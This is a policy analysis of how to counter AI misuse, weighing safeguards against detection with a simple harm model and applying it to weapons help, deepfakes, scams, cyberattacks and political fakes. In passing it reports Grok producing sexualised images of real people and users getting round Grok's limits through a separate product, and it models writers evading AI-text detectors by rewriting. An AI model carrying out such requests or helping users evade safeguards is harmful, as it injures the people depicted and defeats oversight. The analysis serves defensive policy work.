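Kapoor and Narayanan apply their view to governments in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare limits on access to AI with controls on nuclear weapons, which are partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no similar physical bottleneck, and open-weight models are only months behind the leading models. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend on resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their examples include security testing for hospitals and schools, and closer screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

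Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is software that finds security flaws automatically. For years, these tools have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, but they became mainly defensive because defenders used them too. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier changes of this kind were painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They also accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

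In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner explains why restricting access to a dangerous AI ability would help only briefly. Training the best model of the day costs more every year, but the cost of reproducing any given ability falls quickly. Although a government can watch the few companies that build the most advanced systems, it cannot indefinitely keep people from a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, because ever smaller computers will be able to provide it. Toner calls the time before an ability spreads an "adaptation buffer" and supports limited measures that lengthen it, provided that defenders use the time.

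Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that restrictions become less feasible as more developers build advanced AI, and that restrictions also impede beneficial uses. They recommend both restricting AI and reducing the harm it causes once an ability has spread.

A few months is long enough to patch a good deal of software but much too short for some of the biological defences on Toner's list, such as a universal flu vaccine. *Small models, big threats* (2026) also suggests that designing and releasing a biological weapon with AI may be much easier than producing a vaccine and getting it to a population. Toner admits that the buffer may prove too short, or the defences too hard to build. The case for spending the time on adaptation is therefore much stronger for hacking than for biology, where each extra month of prevention is worth more because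 there are fewer other defences.

### Weighing misuse prevented against use lost

Anderljung and Hazell offer a way to compare individual measures, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. It multiplies two ratios:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses / number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse / average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (true positive rate / false positive rate) × (average effect on misuses / average effect on uses)

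The product is the harm a measure prevents divided by the legitimate value it destroys. A result above 1 means the measure does more good than harm, before counting the cost of running it.

The phishing example shows how much targeting matters. Suppose that one in 1,000 persuasive emails is phishing, and that blocking an email prevents all of its effects, good or bad. The error rates below are invented.

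| Measure | Phishing stopped | Honest emails stopped | Harm per phishing email needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on the model that writes the email | 50% | 25% | 500 times the value of an honest email |
| Scanner in the recipient's inbox | 90% | 0.1% | 1.1 times the value of an honest email |

Anderljung and Hazell expect later measures to be better targeted in general, but not always good enough. For toxins, they favour restrictions on the AI system because the harm is severe and an attacker has too many possible targets to protect them all. They would keep drug-discovery models behind an interface, filter out compounds above a set level of toxicity, let approved researchers past the filter and log every output. For phishing, they would mostly improve the inbox scanner, which could compare the sender's address with the recipient's contacts without needing to work out whether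 AI wrote the message.

Their judgement on images has become dated. In 2023 they expected image filters to produce many more false positives than true ones, so they preferred watermarks. A filter might block a harmless request that mentions "breast stroke" and allow one for a horse lying in "a puddle of red liquid". By January 2026, systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta were refusing the same undressing prompts that Grok carried out. Refusing to undress a real person in a photograph now looks like a fairly narrow restriction that hinders honest users little.

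### Rules beforehand or liability afterwards

Economists have studied a similar choice for accidents. Regulation requires people to take precautions in advance, while liability makes them pay for harm they have caused. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four conditions that determine which works better.

| Condition | Favours rules beforehand | Favours liability afterwards |
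|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The authority knows at least as much as the people it regulates | The people running the risk know more |
| Ability to pay | Whoever caused the harm could not pay for all of it | They could pay in full |
| Chance of a lawsuit | They would probably escape one | Victims can find and sue them |
| Administrative cost | Checking everyone is cheap | Checking everyone is expensive, while courts act only after harm occurs |

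Shavell concludes that society should directly constrain activities with significant hazards to health or the environment, and leave typical private wrongs mainly to liability. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), he shows that using both is generally better than using either alone. Regulators know too little about the risk, and liability gives weak incentives to people who may never be sued or could not pay.

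Biological weapons meet two of the conditions for setting rules beforehand, because nobody could pay for the damage from an epidemic and investigators might never find out who started it. However, an AI company understands its own model better than a regulator does, which is a reason to rely on liability instead. A regulator can partly get around this by setting the result a safeguard must achieve and leaving the method to the company.

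Punishment afterwards works better against a teenager who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate than against a scammer abroad. The victim can often work out who the teenager is, but the scammer is hard to find and has usually moved the money. In the scammer's case, the law can make someone else responsible. Anderljung and Hazell cite an American law that lets credit card holders dispute unauthorised charges above $50, which gives the bank a reason to invest in security even though it did nothing wrong.

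Shavell was writing about accidents, and misuse is deliberate. The prospect of paying damages will not make someone who wants to do harm take more care. The four conditions therefore fit AI companies better than misusers, since a company that releases a poorly guarded model is closer to careless than malicious. Even for companies, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds liability weakest in governing the development of advanced AI, where the main question is who is liable for harm that customers do to third parties. Under a negligence rule, a developer that took reasonable care would owe nothing, so a court would first have to decide how strong safeguards must be to count as reasonable.

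### What specialists expect from detection

*The Verification Crisis* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) asked 21 experts to rate five ways of countering AI-made disinformation on a scale from 1 (not effective) to 7 (very effective).

| Strategy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Public literacy | 4.8 |
| Watermarks and C2PA records | 4.2 |
| Government regulation | 4.1 |
| Enforcement by platforms | 3.5 |
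| Technical detection tools | 3.4 |

Eight of the 21 (38%) named detection tools as the least effective of the five. One AI researcher explained that detection becomes statistically harder as models improve. A cybersecurity expert worried that an unreliable tool still seems reliable.

The survey is small, and the sample is not random. Loth and colleagues found people to approach through LinkedIn, highly cited papers and conference programmes, then used those contacts to find others. They collected answers between July and December 2025. Nine respondents were AI researchers or engineers, two were policymakers, and about two thirds came from Europe. The sample is so small that if one respondent had scored detection three points higher, it would not have ranked last.

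The ranking also does not show how to divide effort between prevention and detection, because Loth and colleagues did not ask about refusals or safety classifiers. Literacy, provenance marks, platform enforcement and detection tools all take effect after the output exists. The experts were in effect ranking how much they trusted after-the-fact measures against disinformation, and they preferred marks added in advance to guesses based on the content alone.

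Trust-and-safety professionals are more hopeful. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) reports that they expected generative AI to make moderation faster, easier to scale, and eventually able to handle complex nuance. This contradicts the survey less than it seems to, because the two concern different tasks. The professionals want software that detects terrorist propaganda or sexual abuse, whoever or whatever made it. The tools that did badly in the survey are meant to detect whether AI made something, which is often less useful.

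### A simple model of the choice

A small calculation shows when the next improvement should go to prevention and when to detection. Take the harm that misusers would do if nobody tried to stop them as 1. The share left after both strategies have acted is

H = [u + (1 − u)(1 − p + pq)](1 − dr)

| Symbol | Meaning | Weapon help | Sexual deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | Share of misuse that takes place on uncontrolled systems from the start | 0.1 | 0.7 |
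| p | Share of the remaining misuse that safeguards block | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| q | Share of blocked users who switch to an uncontrolled system | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| d | Share of completed misuse that someone detects | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| r | Share of the harm that a detection averts | 0.1 | 0.6 |

An uncontrolled system, such as an altered open-weight model or a "nudify" site, is one whose operator does not try to prevent the misuse. The values are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

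Of 100 people seeking help with a weapon, 10 start on uncontrolled systems. The other 90 use guarded ones, where safeguards block 81 and miss 9. About 8 of the 81 then switch to uncontrolled systems. In total, 27 people get help. Detection finds half of these cases but averts only a tenth of the harm in each, so about 26% of the original harm remains.

Of 100 people trying to make sexual deepfakes, 70 start on uncontrolled systems. Safeguards block 27 of the other 30, but 16 of those 27 switch to uncontrolled systems, so 89 people still get their pictures. Detection finds half of these cases and averts 60% of the harm in each one it finds, which leaves about 62% of the harm that would occur without safeguards or detection.

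| | Weapon help | Sexual deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Harm left | 25.7% | 62.4% |
| Reduction if p rises from 0.90 to 0.95 | 3.8 points | 0.4 points |
| Reduction if d rises from 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.1 points | 2.7 points |

The same improvement in blocking is worth about nine times as much against weapons as against deepfakes. A simpler form of the equation shows why:

H = (1 − kp)(1 − rd), where k = (1 − u)(1 − q)

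Here k is the share of misuse that perfect safeguards on the controlled systems would end, just as r is the share of harm that perfect detection would avert. It is 0.81 for weapons and 0.12 for deepfakes. An extra point of p reduces harm more than an extra point of d whenever

1/k − p < 1/r − d

For weapons, adding five points to p cuts harm more than adding five points to d at every possible r, if the other values stay the same. The r of 0.1 is pessimistic, since police who read a suspect's requests early enough might stop him from building anything. One could argue for 0.8 instead, but five more points of p would then still cut harm by 2.4 points, compared with 1.1 for five more points of d. With r at 0.1, detection would cut harm more than prevention only if about 89% of this misuse took place on uncontrolled systems.

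The result for deepfakes is more fragile, because it depends on how many people use uncontrolled tools. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable models made to imitate particular people, with just under 15 million downloads since November 2022. Of more than 2,000 that the researchers examined closely, 96% targeted women. These counts show that the tools are widely available but don't measure how much they are used, since one file can produce any number of pictures or none.

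The tools people use can change within days. Fortune (2026) reported that while Grok was undressing people in images on request, the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour from its account on X. Five other leading sites for sexual deepfakes averaged 79 an hour. Even if that means 79 per site, Grok made about 94% of the total. The count excludes images made in private, but it suggests that u can be far below 0.7 when a popular service allows the misuse.

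If u is 0.06 and 60% of blocked users switch, raising p by five points would cut harm by 1.3 points, and raising d by five points would cut it by 2.0. If only 30% switched, raising p would cut harm more, by 2.3 points compared with 1.2. A service with no working safeguard can raise p by far more than five points. With u at 0.06 and 60% switching, raising p from 0 to 0.9 removes about a third of the harm, and other companies had already shown that this increase was possible.

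### Making it harder to switch

For deepfakes, lowering q would also reduce harm. If 55% of blocked users switched instead of 60%, harm would fall by 0.9 points, more than twice the reduction from raising p by five points. App stores, advertising companies and search engines could each help, without relying on AI developers or the police, by making uncontrolled tools harder for casual users to find. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an investigation that found 55 apps for undressing women in Google's app store and 47 in Apple's. Advertisements on large social media platforms send users to such tools, and search engines link directly to them.

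Committed users will look harder for alternatives. Communities that make deepfakes have had up to 100,000 members and have moved readily between platforms. When Reddit banned its r/deepfakes community, many members went to MrDeepfakes. After that site closed in 2025, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found more activity on the sites that remained.

A company can also leave a way round its own safeguard. Five days after X announced limits on editing pictures of real people, the nonprofit AI Forensics analysed 2,000 Grok conversations and found that an overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, according to Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026). Users could avoid the limits by using Grok's website or its separate image tool. In the model, a company that blocks requests in one product but allows them in another has a high p and a high q, and achieves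 little.

### What the model leaves out

The equation doesn't account for how much effort each point of improvement takes. With the values above, raising d by a point against weapons is the better choice only if it takes less than one twenty-eighth of the effort of raising p by a point. For deepfakes, raising p is the better choice only if a point takes less than about a sixth of the effort of a point of d. These margins are wide, but the real differences in effort could exceed them. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 may take only ordinary refusal training, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.96 may take months of work and block many honest biologists.

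If every point of prevention or detection cost the same, the equation implies that spending the whole budget on one strategy would always be best, because the more misuse either strategy handles, the less is left for the other. Splitting the budget makes sense because each additional point costs more than the last.

Prevention and detection also differ in when the defender pays for them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models attacks on financial systems, where prevention means removing weaknesses an attacker could exploit. It treats prevention as a stock that lasts once built, and detection as a service the defender pays for continuously. An attacker who finds fewer weaknesses also gains ability more slowly, but growing ability opens new weaknesses, so no fixed amount of prevention is enough forever. Safeguards on AI models don't last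 as long, because developers have to renew them for each new model and each new jailbreak.

The two defences can also fail on the same people, but the equation assumes that someone who gets past a safeguard is as easy to detect as anyone else. Suppose safeguards stop 90 of 100 misusers and detection would catch half of a typical group. The equation then predicts that five of the remaining ten will escape. But those ten are probably the most skilled, and if detection catches only one of them, nine will escape, nearly twice as many as predicted.

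Prevention and detection compete less than they may seem to, because each can help the other. Blocked requests can prompt investigations, and investigations can improve filters.

### People who adapt to detection

The equation also treats d as fixed, although people change their behaviour once they know about a detector. Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, model a writer who chooses what fraction α of a task to give to a language model and how much to rewrite the result afterwards. The writer maximises

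quality − β·(1 if flagged, otherwise 0) − γ(1 − α) − cost of rewriting

where β is the penalty for a flag and γ is the extra cost of doing the whole task without AI. The detector looks at only one feature of the text, such as stock phrases, while quality depends on other features too.

They prove that introducing a detector can make some people use AI more. The example below uses invented numbers to show how this can happen to a writer who must choose between two whole drafts that take equal effort.

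| | Own draft | AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the arguments | 6 | 8 |
| Loss from stock phrases and errors | 1 | 4 |
| Net value without a detector | 5 | 4 |
| Cost of removing the phrases and errors | 3 | 4.5 |
| Net value after removing them | 3 | 3.5 |

Without a detector, the writer uses his own draft unchanged. If a detector would flag both drafts and the penalty is severe, he has to clean up whichever one he uses. Cleaning removes the AI draft's main disadvantage, so he switches to it for its better arguments. A harsher penalty would not make him switch back, because he avoids it by cleaning the draft.

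A detector can also lower the quality of people's work. If rewriting takes a lot of effort, a writer who would have produced better work with AI may use it less to avoid being flagged. Jagadeesan and colleagues also find cases in which quality rises or stays the same, so the effect varies from person to person.

Researchers looked for signs of adaptation in 3,000 computer science abstracts from each month between 2013 and 2025. Many more style words became suddenly popular and then declined between 2022 and 2025 than in any earlier three-year period they examined. Authors may have learned which words look AI-made and removed them, but newer language models may also use those words less.

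The model assumes that people know exactly where the detector's threshold lies, which makes evasion easier than it often is. Anderljung and Hazell recommend not disclosing the details of such measures for this reason, much as speed cameras work less well when drivers know where they are.

In the model, detection cannot increase AI use if rewriting is impossible or if the feature that triggers a flag also improves the output. The second condition suggests that misuse detectors should check for something the misuser needs, because such a check is harder to evade than one for signs of AI. A scammer can remove stock phrases from a message, and may improve it by doing so, but he can't remove the account the victim must pay into without losing the money.

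### Where the next unit of effort should go

Recent trends make prevention more attractive where companies have invested in it. Experts now need longer than in 2024 to jailbreak leading closed models for help with weapons. Open detectors have become less accurate on new generators, while the best commercial image detectors have roughly kept their accuracy. More companies now mark their output, but *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) identifies poor coordination between providers as the main obstacle to using those marks at scale. Open-weight models continue to reach the same abilities as closed ones months later, which raises u for any given ability.

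In the equation, improving detection is worth just as much after detectors become less accurate. Five more points of d are worth 2.7 points against deepfakes whether d starts at 0.5 or 0.3. But each point becomes more expensive to gain from passive detectors, so more of the money should go to other ways of finding misuse, such as victims' reports, fingerprint matching and payment checks.

The entries below are judgements based on this evidence, not results of the equation alone.

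| Kind of misuse | Next unit of effort | What would change the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon help | Prevention | Open models that give the same help |
| Cyberattacks | Prevention on the newest models, while defenders fix flaws | Open models that catch up before the fixes reach users |
| Sexual deepfakes | Detection and fast removal, except where a popular service lacks basic safeguards | Slow removal, or proof that few blocked users switch |
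| Scams | Detection, mainly around the payment | Monitoring that recognises scam operations before they reach victims |
| Political fakes | Detection, concentrated on disputed items | Fakes that spread too close to a vote for anyone to check |

The entry for weapons holds only as long as open models don't supply the same help. If they did, and u rose from 0.1 to 0.7, five more points of p would cut harm by only 1.3 points. Five more points of d would cut it by even less, 0.4 points. Neither would be enough, since 72% of the harm would remain even with the increase in p. Raising r would help much more. If suppliers screened orders well enough for detections to avert 30% of the harm instead of 10%, harm would fall by almost 8 points. Screening takes time to set up, so governments have reason to pay for it while the safeguards on closed models still work.

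In cybersecurity, defenders can make better use of a delay because software makers can often fix flaws within weeks. Detection during an attack often comes too late, since an intruder may need only a few hours. But strict filters obstruct the people who fix flaws, so part of the money for prevention should go to verifying security professionals. Once an open model has the same ability, more refusals by closed models would mostly hinder defenders.

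The value of finding a deepfake depends on how quickly the platform removes it. If harm is proportional to views and half of the remaining views arrive each day, an r of 0.6 requires removal about 18 hours after posting. Removal after 48 hours gives an r of 0.25. Five more points of d then cut harm by 1.1 points, about twice as much as five more points of p. After 96 hours r is 0.06, and prevention becomes the better use of effort. A platform that takes two days would gain most from removing deepfakes faster. Cutting its removal time to 18 hours would reduce harm by almost 16 points, even if it found no more deepfakes than before.

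For scams, detection deserves more of the effort because a model usually cannot recognise them and a bank sometimes can. A check before the payment can prevent the whole loss, and a warning to someone who has already started paying can prevent further losses. The exception is fraud that a user openly describes to the model. One agent in Sun and colleagues' study refused far more fraud tasks than the others, so some developers could probably prevent more fraud with little effort by improving their models' training. This would mostly stop careless scammers, of whom there are many.

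Much of the harm from political fakes, unlike sexual ones, depends on people believing them, so a prompt and credible correction can undo part of it. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) examined two major elections and found that law, reputation and social context already restrained deceptive fakes of candidates. Campaigns have reputations to protect, unlike anonymous forum users. The paper calls for detection that scales and works alongside local knowledge, including in countries where tools built for English perform poorly.

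Checking everything thoroughly would cost too much. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) recommends tiers, with the strongest verification and human review for the highest-risk cases. A video of a candidate that is spreading quickly in the last week of a campaign would qualify, unlike an obvious joke. Tiers also raise the base rate of misuse among fully checked items, so a larger share of the flags will be correct. They work less well against thousands of bland posts that create a false impression of public opinion, because no single post is worth a fact-checker's time. Platforms and AI providers have a better chance of finding those posts by looking for many accounts under the same control.
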